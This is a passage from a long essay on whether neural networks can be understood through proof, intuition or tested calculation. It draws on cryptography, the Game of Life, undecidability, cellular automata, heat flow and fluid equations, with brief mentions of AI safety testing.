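Barak agrees with part of this. He recalls that Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined "polynomial time", warned against letting any rigid criterion hold back the practical development of algorithms. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and computer scientists commonly call such algorithms efficient. But Barak argues that for anyone who wants to understand a subject in general, and isn't looking for a particular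 answer, it makes sense to start with the parts that are easiest to study and work outwards.

Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy shows how much a simple, well-lit case can yield. Number the letters of the alphabet from 0 to 25. To send a letter M, choose a key K at random from the same 26 numbers and send

C = M + K, subtracting 26 if the sum is 26 or more.

Suppose an eavesdropper sees C = 7. For every possible letter M, exactly one key gives 7, and all the keys are equally likely. The chance of seeing a 7 is therefore 1/26 whatever the message was, so the 7 reveals nothing about it. The same holds for a longer message if every letter gets a fresh random key. The argument covers every method of attack, including those nobody has thought of, because C contains no information about the message.

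The argument also shows when it fails. If the sender uses the same key for two letters, subtracting one coded letter from the other cancels the key and reveals how far apart the two letters are in the alphabet. A clerk with years of practice might easily think that reusing a key was harmless, since the coded messages look just as scrambled as before.

A cipher designer who relies on working knowledge is worse off than Watt was. The owner of a steam engine can see that it burns less coal, but the users of a cipher cannot tell whether an enemy has secretly broken it. The builders of AI systems are like Watt when they test what a network can do, and more like the cipher designer when they look for hidden faults.

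### What LeCun trusts

LeCun still rejects the charge that deep learning is alchemy. VentureBeat reported that when the word came up again in 2023, he posted that people who think theory has magical properties are too quick to dismiss real engineering and empirical science. He linked to his talk at *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*, an event at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In the talk, he grouped deep learning with the telescope and the steam engine as engineering science.

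In 2026 he went further and questioned whether equations are always the right goal. He told Manyika that nobody can derive the properties of complicated materials directly from quantum mechanics. For example, two stacked sheets of carbon atoms become a superconductor when one is rotated 1.1 degrees relative to the other, and physicists find this extremely difficult to explain. He recommends training a network on data to predict such collective behaviour. The network may explain nothing, but it can be accurate enough to use and much faster than calculating from the basic laws.

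LeCun does not substitute intuition for the missing equations. He recommends models that earn trust when their predictions come true. He also insists that researchers publish their work, because they can otherwise fool themselves, and he describes the whole scientific method as a way to avoid this. In industrial laboratories, he has seen ideas rise through management and come to seem amazing because nobody challenged or checked them.

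His own career includes an example, though he doesn't present it as one. For at least ten years he trained networks to predict what happens next in a video, hoping that they would learn how the world works. He had long argued that networks should learn by prediction, and he was right, but he did not expect the method to succeed mainly with text, which did not particularly interest him. Even one of the most experienced people in the field could learn only from experiments where his principle would work.

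### Goertzel and the track record

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended informal thinking on broader grounds. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (January 2012), he debated Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Muehlhauser recommended what he called technical rationality, which means trying to reason by the laws of logic, probability and decision theory, and to correct for the known ways human brains break those laws. Goertzel replied that ordinary careful thinking, which he called semi-formal rationality, "has a great track record", since it produced science, mathematics and technology. He said technical rationality had no such record, so he saw no reason to expect much from it.

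Goertzel also argued that no mind with limited computing power is covered by the mathematical proof that probability theory is the only consistent way to reason under uncertainty. The proof assumes, roughly, that a reasoner who reaches the same conclusion by two routes gives it the same probability both times. People don't manage this. For example, an engineer might give a new set of training data a 50 per cent chance of helping and, if it does, a larger model a 40 per cent chance of helping as well, which makes a 20 per cent chance that both help. Starting with the larger model, the same engineer might give it 60 per cent and, if it helps, the data 50 per cent, which makes 30 per cent for the same event. Staying consistent across many questions would take a great deal of computing, since just thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers.

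Muehlhauser answered that finite minds can approximate ideal probabilistic reasoning and don't have to achieve it in full. He thought science did better than faith or tradition because it came closer to that ideal. Goertzel thought this was a naive account of history because it ignored the social side of science, including how a community decides what counts as evidence.

Goertzel is right that people need not ground their methods of reasoning in axioms before using them. But this gives engineers' hunches less support than it seems to, because semi-formal rationality, as he describes it, includes mathematics and experimental science. Its successes come from derivations and measurements at least as much as from intuition, and Goertzel's own AI design relies heavily on probability theory.

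Goertzel also advised people to listen to their "heart, gut and intuition", even when the logical reasons for what these prompt are not apparent. His view of extrasensory perception in the dialogue is an example of the risk. He strongly suspected that it is real, and he thought that controlled experiments might miss part of it because the effect could depend on the whole situation, including the experimenter's state of mind. Experiments can do little to correct a belief if their failures can be explained this way.

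### Seeing a consequence without calculating it

Some philosophers of science hold that a kind of intuition is part of understanding itself. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test for whether scientists find a theory *intelligible*, meaning that they can work with it. As *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) explains, scientists pass if they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, the kinetic theory describes a gas as fast-moving molecules. Anyone who grasps it can see that heating a gas in a closed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) likewise counts the ability to anticipate outcomes without a full derivation as a sign of understanding a theory.

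This is very close to first-principles intuition. An engineer who sees that large steps are risky in steep valleys passes the test for gradient descent. Nguyen mentions a similar case in the theory of learning from examples, which has proven bounds on how much worse a system can do on new data than on its training data. The bounds are loose, but they help explain why networks trained on more data often do better on new cases, and an engineer can understand this without deriving the bounds.

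Yet the criterion supports only part of working knowledge. An engineer who remembers that a learning rate of 0.1 worked last time has not recognised a consequence of any theory. De Regt also holds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, is consistent, and fits the observations. Engineers have such an explanation for why a training run diverges, but nothing comparable for why a chatbot wrote one poem and not another.

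Unlike the engineer, a physicist who foresees that the pressure will rise can usually also do the calculation, or ask a colleague to do it, and will learn from the result if the intuition was wrong. De Regt and Dieks describe people who can do without the calculation on a given occasion, but nobody has such a calculation for much of what a large network does.

People can also feel that they understand something when they do not. *Understanding Physics* (2021) reports the philosopher J. D. Trout's objection that scientists throughout history have felt sure of explanations that were wrong. De Regt and Dieks have a partial answer, because they test an ability instead of the feeling, and one can compare what scientists expect with what happens. But a reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, worries in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that a story invented to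 fit the facts could still count as an explanation by de Regt's standards. The story that batch normalisation works by reducing "internal covariate shift" is easy to think with, and engineers who believed it used the technique very successfully.

Eighteenth-century chemistry shows how useful a false theory can be. Chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. They could explain why a candle in a closed jar goes out (the air can hold no more phlogiston), and the theory guided work that led to the discovery of new gases. De Regt accepts that these chemists had some understanding. But if a metal loses phlogiston when roasted, it should become lighter, and it actually becomes heavier. Chemists knew this, but most did not consider it fatal to the theory because they cared more about the qualities of substances than their quantities. Antoine Lavoisier took the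 weights seriously and found that the metal was absorbing part of the air.

### Knowing what one has made

Engineers might claim a more direct kind of knowledge, since they made the system. Philosophers have long debated the idea that we know best, or perhaps only, what we have made. Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, counts Francis Bacon, Thomas Hobbes and Giambattista Vico among them. In his own example, Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee while Bob is out of the room. Bob has to taste the coffee or ask Alice before he knows that it is sweet, but Alice knows without doing either, because she planned to make it sweet and carried out the plan.

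Floridi argues that Alice and Bob know the same fact but differ in how they can account for it. Bob observed that the statement "the coffee is sweet" is true, whereas Alice made it true. Her knowledge depends on experience in that she had to act in the world, but she did not need to look at the result. Floridi's definition is that a maker can know a statement in this way if she can come to know it by making it true through her interaction with the system.

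By this definition, engineers know a good deal about a neural network. Karpathy knows how many weights his name-inventing program has because he chose that number. But the training procedure set their values, and he had to run the program to see which names it would print. Like Bob tasting the coffee, he has to observe the result to learn what training determined.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly argues that people cannot know which algorithm a trained network carries out, because the network develops it during training without anyone designing it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the same distinction as Hinton in May 2023, VentureBeat reported. Asked whether ChatGPT had surprised him even though he had built it, he said it had, because "what we build is a process which builds the thing".

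Floridi also assumes in his example that Alice succeeds, setting aside ordinary mistakes. If someone has filled the sugar bowl with salt, Alice will be just as confident, and Bob will discover the mistake before she does. The assumption is fair for a philosopher asking what kind of knowledge a successful maker has. Engineers cannot make it when they are asking whether a network has acquired the goals they intended, because they do not yet know whether they have succeeded.

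In *A defence of constructionism*, Floridi (2011) also holds that making something is not enough to know it. People know something when they can build it, or at least simulate or model it, and can also fit what they learn into the right network of relations that account for it. Engineers who train a neural network meet the first condition, but the second is the understanding that Rahimi said was missing.

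The makers have one advantage over someone who has only the finished chatbot, because they can retrain the network with one thing changed, such as the data, the learning rate or the number of layers, and see what difference it makes. But they learn this by experiment, and what they learn holds for the changes they have tried.

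## The view that no derivation can be had

Richard Loosemore, who objected on the SL4 list shortly before Wilson argued for a guarantee, believed that an intelligent machine would behave in ways that no mathematics could derive from its local rules. He thought no theory could spare its builders from having to run it to find out what it did, much as engineers now retrain a network and watch what changes.

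### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore started from systems made of many similar parts, each simple but able to do a little computing. The parts exchange messages, respond to outside influences and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some freeze soon after being switched on. A few settle into orderly behaviour, and Loosemore called only these "complex". They often show large-scale regularities that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. Similar regularities appear in systems with very different rules.

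Loosemore did not expect better mathematics to make such a derivation possible. Anyone can write down equations that nobody can solve, and he thought the solvable ones had always been a tiny fraction of the whole. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and clearly specified set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers neither provable nor refutable. Loosemore agreed with those who have believed since then that many systems are impossible to solve, not just very hard.

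An intelligent machine has to acquire its own knowledge and connect its ideas to the world, and Loosemore thought it would need adaptive, interacting parts to do so. A machine with such parts is more or less a complex system. If so, its designers cannot be sure what they have made until a complete version has developed in contact with a real environment. They also cannot absolutely guarantee that it will be friendly, though Loosemore allowed that there might be other indications that it will be.

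This argument counts against a designer's intuition as much as against proof. Loosemore's opponents regarded probability theory as the standard for good reasoning, and he accused them of assuming that a machine whose parts were built on that theory would also reason well as a whole. That assumption is an intuition from first principles. Loosemore compared it to tiling a gently curved surface with a pattern made for a flat one. The pattern seems to fit in any small area, but it cannot cover the whole surface. The argument counts less against tuning, because an engineer who tunes a system has to run it.

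Loosemore (2006) wrote in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* that the signs pointed overwhelmingly to an AGI having to be complex, though he did not claim this was certain. He thought people could build one by other methods. He later published the argument as a paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007). As a remedy, he proposed systematic experiments to discover which local mechanisms lead to which overall behaviour.

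Part of Loosemore's argument still holds, since engineers still have to run a chatbot to learn what it will do. The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody seems able to derive this" to "nobody can". His main example was the Game of Life, which is simple enough to check by hand.

### A glider, step by step

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life has no players. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all the cells change at once according to two rules:

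- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells, shown here as #:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
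....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Counting live neighbours confirms the first step. The live cells in the top row and at the left of the third row each have one live neighbour, so they die. The other three live cells have two or three and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three and come alive, one at the left of the second row and the other directly below the middle of the third. The dead cell in the middle of the glider has five, so it stays dead.

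The remaining steps work in the same way, and after four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. Because the rules are the same everywhere on the grid, the next four steps must repeat the move. After four million steps on an otherwise empty grid, a glider will therefore be exactly a million cells lower and a million cells to the right.

The rules of Conway's Game of Life contain nothing about movement, and no cell ever moves. The glider's motion is emergent, but anyone can derive it from the rules in a few minutes. The derivation proves how the glider will move at every future step, provided its path is empty.

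Loosemore had asked for much more than this. He wanted equations that would derive *all* the game's regular forms from its rules, and he was sure that none existed. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because a computer could run every pattern that fits in a 3-by-3 square for three steps, then every pattern in a 4-by-4 square for four steps, and so on, noting each one that returns to its starting shape. It would find the glider in the second round and eventually every other pattern that repeats. But Loosemore would hardly have called that a derivation, because it amounts to playing the game and watching. It is also far too slow to be practical, since a 6-by-6 square has about 69 billion possible patterns.

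Engineers also face the reverse problem of finding local rules that produce the behaviour they want. A proof that gliders move is little help to someone who wants a pattern that does something else. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, calls the design and control of emergent properties an "elusive goal".

### Why no method settles every pattern

Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life die out and others keep changing for ever. No method can determine, for every pattern, which will happen. This follows from a result Alan Turing published in 1936, which showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The problem of determining this is called the *halting problem*.

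Suppose a program, H, could correctly determine whether any program would stop on a given input. One could then write another program, P, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. P then runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When P is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about P and no such program can exist.

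This matters for Life because the game can act as a computer. Gliders can carry information from one place to another, and Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, give Life as a well-known example of a universal system, one that can carry out any computation. Life is also a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* treats the question of whether a universal automaton ever settles into a quiet state as its version of the halting problem. No method can predict the fate of every pattern, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

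Mathematicians call such a question *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A particular case may still be easy to answer, as with the glider. Gu and colleagues give another example from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost any question about how a program's output depends on its input. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it squares its input, but it may well be possible to tell for a particular program.

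Undecidability doesn't by itself prevent engineers from guaranteeing something about an AI, because they choose its design. For example, a program always stops if every loop in it has a limit fixed in advance, and we can know this without solving the halting problem. Wilson, who wanted to prove only that an AI's goals would stay within a certain region, could likewise look for a design that made the proof possible.

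Undecidability also requires unlimited space. On a 10-by-10 grid, Life has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so every pattern must eventually return to an earlier state, and a computer can in principle run the pattern until it does. The same is true of any AI system with a fixed amount of memory that takes no new input. But a finite problem can still be infeasible in practice. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through all the grid's states.

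### Magnets that compute

Gu and colleagues showed that undecidability also affects quantities that physicists care about. They used the *Ising model*, a grid of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin is in state 0 or 1, and only neighbouring spins interact. The energy of an arrangement is

H = Σ cᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ Mᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the state of spin i, cᵢⱼ sets how strongly spins i and j interact, and Mᵢ is the effect of an outside magnetic field on spin i. Gu and colleagues asked about the arrangement with the lowest energy.

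Such a grid can perform computations. Suppose two neighbouring spins a and b have c = −2 between them and M = 1 for each. Their energy is a + b − 2ab, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. If something outside the pair fixes a, the energy is lowest when b has the same value. Larger blocks of spins can carry out any logical operation in the same way. Gu and colleagues joined such blocks so that successive layers of the grid hold successive states of a cellular automaton, with the starting pattern fixed along one edge. Anyone who could find the lowest-energy arrangement of every such grid could therefore solve the halting problem.

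Physicists rarely care about individual spins, but Gu and colleagues found that averages are in general no easier to derive. They added blocks whose spins are all 0 or all 1, depending on the state of one cell in the automaton. If these blocks are large enough, they dominate the grid's *magnetisation*, the proportion of spins in state 1. Anyone who knew the magnetisation could then work out roughly what proportion of the automaton's cells are alive over its whole history, which is undecidable too. The method also works for most other standard quantities.

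So for any such quantity, there is at least one grid whose value nobody can prove. If every grid's value had a proof, a computer could find the value by checking every possible proof in turn, and this would be an algorithm for an undecidable problem.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result in quantum physics. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between the lowest state of a system of many particles and the next state up. It determines much of how a material behaves at low energies, and phase transitions, in which a material changes form, occur when it vanishes. They showed that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether there is a gap. For any consistent set of axioms, there are also particular systems where the axioms do not settle the question.

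Both results limit what can be derived, but neither shows that the behaviour of typical materials can't be. Gu and colleagues built their undecidable grids to act as computers, and they acknowledge that many Ising grids can be solved. They only suggest that physicists may lack an exact solution for the three-dimensional Ising model because none exists. They also grant that most scientists would consider any finite system computable, but defend using infinite grids by arguing that physicists understand real materials through ideas, such as phase transitions, that strictly apply only to infinite systems.

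Gu and colleagues conclude that the search for large-scale laws may require experiments, simulations or insight as well as logic. Intuition may therefore help in the search, but that doesn't make it reliable. If no proof can determine a grid's magnetisation, a physicist with a strong hunch about it still has to measure or simulate finite grids to test it.

### Predicting without the details

Some questions are decidable but have no quick answer. An engineer can find the error on the parabola after 50 steps by putting t = 50 into a formula, without computing the first 49. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut, so that nobody can know their state after a million steps without running all million or doing an equally long calculation. He called these systems *computationally irreducible*. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*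 (2011) treats the idea as a conjecture that still needs a robust formal definition.

Irreducibility is closer to the problem of predicting a chatbot than undecidability is. A computer can work out what a chatbot will write, because it does so whenever someone uses the chatbot. Engineers would like to know whether there is a quicker way to predict the output, or one that covers many conversations at once.

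An irreducible system may still be predictable in less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the simplest cellular automata, which run on a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives an outcome for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

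Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to *coarse-grain* each rule, that is, to describe the system by a few broad quantities and ignore the detail of its parts. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that governed the blocks. They accepted a new rule only if running the original rule and then reading off the block values gave exactly the same result as reading off the block values first and then running the new rule.

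Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with rule 146, whose behaviour looks random. Under this rule a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one neighbour is black. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow a much simpler rule, under which a block is black three steps later only if it and both neighbouring blocks are black now.

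One can check by hand why this works. Suppose three cells in a row are black after a step. If the middle cell had been white before the step, it would have needed a black neighbour to turn black, but that neighbour, being next to a white cell, would have turned white. So the middle cell was already black, and both its neighbours must have been black for it to stay black. They stayed black too, so the cells beyond them were also black. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five in a row. A solid black stretch loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new stretch of three or more can form. A starting stretch of 101 black cells will be down to 3 after 49 steps, whatever happens around it.

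When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small part of the starting row, the difference spread without limit through the fine detail, but the blocks behaved exactly as before.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether they had failed on the other 16 for some deep reason or because their computers were too slow. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110, which is universal, had such a proof, and the predictable law they found for it tells an observer almost nothing. The law is that the sequence white, black, white, black, white can occur in the starting row but never appears again.

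Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with a universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, in which each cell has 14 possible states. The design leaves part of the rule unspecified, and they completed it so that cells in those cases don't change. A coarser version, which groups cells into blocks of two, then tracks only three kinds of lasting structure. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' result that no method can derive the averages of every system. Someone may still find a coarse law for a particular system, even a universal one.

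Finding such a law takes some luck or judgement. Israeli and Goldenfeld had no general method for choosing what the blocks should record, so for blocks of up to four cells they tried every way of sorting the blocks into black and white. There are 65,534 ways for blocks of four, and more than four billion for blocks of five. As they note, physicists usually choose what to average by physical intuition and an understanding of the system. Intuition is valuable here because it narrows the search, and a calculation can then show whether the choice was right.

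Israeli and Goldenfeld were optimistic because physicists usually want only coarse information. Engineers often do too, such as when they want to know a network's average error. But a rare failure, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon once in a million conversations, is a detail that a law about averages may not cover.

### Impossible, or only unknown

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence, they say, is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can make a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Loosemore thought that engineers could build an intelligent machine without being able to derive its behaviour, whereas Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers cannot build one without an adequate model.

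Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith conflate two meanings of "cannot". The "Epistemic Cannot" means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, while the "Logical Cannot" means that there can be no such method. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger version and compare it to the halting problem. But Turing proved that a program able to decide whether any given program halts would lead to a contradiction, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They rely on the failures of existing methods, and on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come.

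Rapaport finds nothing closer to a proof than their claim that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Such errors do ruin detailed forecasts, but they need not ruin every forecast. In rule 146, for example, a small change can spread without limit while the law for solid black stretches still holds exactly.

Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas he would ask whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers. He points out that steam engines and computers are among Landgrebe and Smith's examples of systems that resist mathematical analysis, and people have built both. The same is true of neural networks, though their success doesn't prove that AGI is possible.

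Loosemore's case has a similar gap. He observed that certain regularities did not appear to be derivable and concluded that some of the derivations do not exist. His practical advice doesn't depend on that conclusion, because as long as nobody has the derivation, designers have to build a system and test it to learn what it does.

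## The view that tested calculation can do without proof

Designers who cannot prove what a system will do can try to calculate it, rather than only building it and watching. Physicists, who rarely have a proof either, calculate with approximations that nobody has fully justified, compare the results with measurements, and keep the approximations that pass. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that the same method will work for neural networks.

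### A mechanics of learning

The group calls its proposed theory *learning mechanics* because it treats training as movement. Gradients push a network's weights through the space of possible weights, much as forces push an object through space. The theory should start from the rules of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can test. It may use unproved assumptions, provided that experiments support them and someone eventually explains them. It should also leave out most of the detail, because a theory as complex as the network itself would not be useful. The group hopes the theory will greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, improve the choice of training data, and give work on safety a firmer basis. It also wants the theory to be intuitive, so that engineers can draw their intuition from it rather than use intuition as a substitute.

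*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, written by a researcher who does this kind of work, welcomes the shift from proof to tested calculation. Theorists of machine learning have often come from computer science, which usually aims for formal proof, and they may have neglected unproven models that explain real data. Physicists catch many mistakes without proofs. For example, a formula for how an object falls through air should give the same answer for an extremely dense object as if there were no air, and hardly any acceleration for an extremely light one. If it fails either check, it is wrong.

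Learning mechanics has an advantage over physics. Physicists had to infer their laws from observation, and Newton's turned out to be a special case of Einstein's. Engineers write the rules of training themselves and can measure whatever happens in a network. Simon told Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, that neuroscientists can measure little in a brain by comparison. He and his co-authors see complexity as the obstacle. Each weight's gradient depends on the other weights, so nobody can solve the system one weight at a time, and nobody has found a simple description of the data.

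### Averages and worst cases

Wilson wanted a bound that always holds, whereas Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of what happens on average. Gas pressure illustrates why. The laws of motion allow all the molecules in a box to gather in the left half, leaving no pressure on the right-hand wall. The only strict guarantee is therefore that the pressure on that wall is at least zero, which is useless. But even with just 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all on the left is about 1 in 10³⁰. Physicists ignore this possibility and predict the pressure very accurately.

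Machine learning theorists spent years trying to prove worst-case limits on how far a network's performance could drop from its training examples to new ones. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes an experiment from 2016 that discouraged them. Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in two standard collections, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "ship". On the collection with ten categories, networks memorised every label.

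Such a network gets all its training examples right but can only guess on new photographs, where it is right about 10 per cent of the time, a gap of 90 percentage points. Any proven limit that depends only on the network and the training method must allow for that gap, so it cannot rule out that a network trained on the *correct* labels would also do no better than guessing. Real networks do far better, so the explanation must also involve the data.

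But a chatbot differs importantly from a gas because people search for prompts that will make it misbehave, whereas nobody arranges the molecules of a gas. They need only one prompt that works, however well the chatbot behaves on average.

### Two centuries of Fourier's law

In 1822 Joseph Fourier published a law for the flow of heat through a material:

heat flow per square metre = κ × temperature difference / thickness.

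The number κ is the material's conductivity, which people measure. For ordinary brick it is about 0.7 watts per metre per degree. A brick wall 20 centimetres thick, with air at 20 °C on one side and 0 °C on the other, therefore loses 0.7 × 20 / 0.2 = 70 watts through each square metre. A wall twice as thick loses half as much. Engineers have relied on Fourier's law for two centuries. Fourier did not have to know what heat was, and many of his contemporaries thought it was an invisible fluid.

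Deriving the law from the motion of atoms is much harder. In 2000 Federico Bonetto, Joel Lebowitz and Luc Rey-Bellet reviewed the attempts and found no rigorous derivation for any system whose particles obey only Newton's laws. The natural starting point is an imaginary crystal whose atoms are joined by perfect springs, because physicists can solve its motion exactly. But vibrations in this crystal pass through one another without scattering, and the heat flow doesn't fall as the crystal gets longer. A wall made of it would lose as much heat at one metre thick as at ten centimetres.

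Fourier's law holds in real materials because the forces between atoms are not perfectly springlike, so vibrations scatter. These forces also make the motion too complicated for anyone to follow exactly. Mathematicians have proved the law for models that add random jolts to the atoms' motion, but a full proof would have to derive this disorder rather than assume it.

Simon and colleagues point out that physicists build their intuition on simple systems they can solve, such as the harmonic oscillator, a weight on a perfect spring. A crystal made of such oscillators gives the wrong intuition about heat. Learning mechanics runs the same risk, and something similar has already happened with neural networks. Theorists could solve one model of infinitely wide networks exactly, but the patterns these networks detect hardly changed during training, whereas the patterns real networks detect do change.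 *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls this theory beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn". Experiments exposed the mistake, and theorists moved on to a better model.

### From colliding spheres to flowing water

The equations for the flow of water and air have a similar history. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes worked them out in the first half of the nineteenth century by applying Newton's laws to a small parcel of fluid:

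ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f.

The left side is the parcel's density ρ times its acceleration, where u is its velocity. The right side adds up the push from differences in the pressure p, the drag of neighbouring fluid, which depends on the viscosity μ, and any outside force f. A further condition keeps the fluid from piling up anywhere. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, people use the equations for weather forecasts, aircraft design, ocean research and studies of blood flow.

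The equations treat a fluid as continuous, though it consists of molecules. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation of such laws from the motion of particles. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced one in 2025, for a gas of hard spheres that bounce off one another without losing energy. Their derivation uses Boltzmann's equation, which tracks the share of spheres at each position and velocity. Oscar Lanford had derived that equation from colliding spheres in 1975, but only for a period shorter than the typical time between a sphere's collisions. Deng, Hani and Ma extended the derivation to any period over which Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. They then derived the equations of fluid flow, including one for heat conduction.

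Their proof needs strong assumptions. The spheres start out almost independent of one another, in a box where anything that leaves on one side comes back on the other. The number of spheres N grows without limit while their diameter d shrinks, and N × d² stays roughly fixed so that a sphere still travels about as far between collisions. If the diameter falls to a tenth, there must be a hundred times as many spheres, each with a thousandth of the volume, so together they fill a tenth as much space. In the limit, the fraction of the box they fill falls to zero. This is a reasonable idealisation of thin air but not of water, whose molecules are packed closely together. Engineers still calculate the flow of water in a pipe without such a proof.

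Engineers have also used the Navier–Stokes equations without knowing whether, under them, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for either a proof that the motion always stays smooth or an example in which it breaks down. The example may include a smooth outside force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents an unreleased AI system's proof that a fluid can break down. As Mint explains, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel, so the force remains smooth, and the total energy stays finite. Because the example uses an outside force, it leaves open whether a fluid can also break down without one.

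OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem. In the days after the announcement, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) nevertheless treats the problem as solved. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

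If the proof that the fluid equations can break down is right, it will hardly change how anyone designs a wing. Engineers already know from measurement that the equations work for ordinary flows, and no real fluid can reach infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing a fluid before its speed becomes infinite. But two centuries of measurements left open whether the equations could break down, because the breakdown in the proof occurs in conditions that nobody had tested.

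### A material that changes every few months

Engineers had good reasons to trust both laws without a derivation. People in many laboratories had repeatedly measured the flow of heat and of water, and the materials stayed the same, so copper conducts heat today as it did in Fourier's time. People also learned where the laws fail. Fourier's law, for example, breaks down in silicon films so thin that vibrations cross them without scattering. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be similarly "humble", with researchers teaching each result along with its limits.

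Physicists can also tell when a measurement on one system applies to another. Whether water flows smoothly through a pipe or becomes turbulent depends on a single quantity, the Reynolds number:

density × speed × pipe diameter / viscosity.

For water moving at 10 centimetres a second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, the Reynolds number is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.001 = 2,000. Experiments show that flow in a pipe usually stays smooth up to about 2,300, so the water should flow smoothly, but at twice the speed it will probably be turbulent. An engineer can work this out without solving the equations of fluid flow. The engineer can also test a pipe half as wide at twice the speed and expect the same kind of flow, because the Reynolds number is the same.

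Simon told Imbue that theorists have found a rule for carrying settings such as the learning rate from a small network to a large one, and compared it to the rules engineers use to learn about a bridge from a scale model. He also said that methods for training large networks have settled down in recent years, which makes them easier to study. So the training process is starting to look like a stable material. Engineers can repeat a small training run hundreds of times under controlled conditions and check whether a formula for the loss holds.

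Developers release a new model every few months, trained on different data and often by a changed procedure. If testers find that the old model almost never gives dangerous medical advice, they cannot assume the same of its successor, just as they could not use copper's measured conductivity for a new alloy. Engineers can use the Reynolds number to help judge whether two fluid flows are similar, but they have no equivalent measure to show when two models are alike in the respects that matter for honesty.

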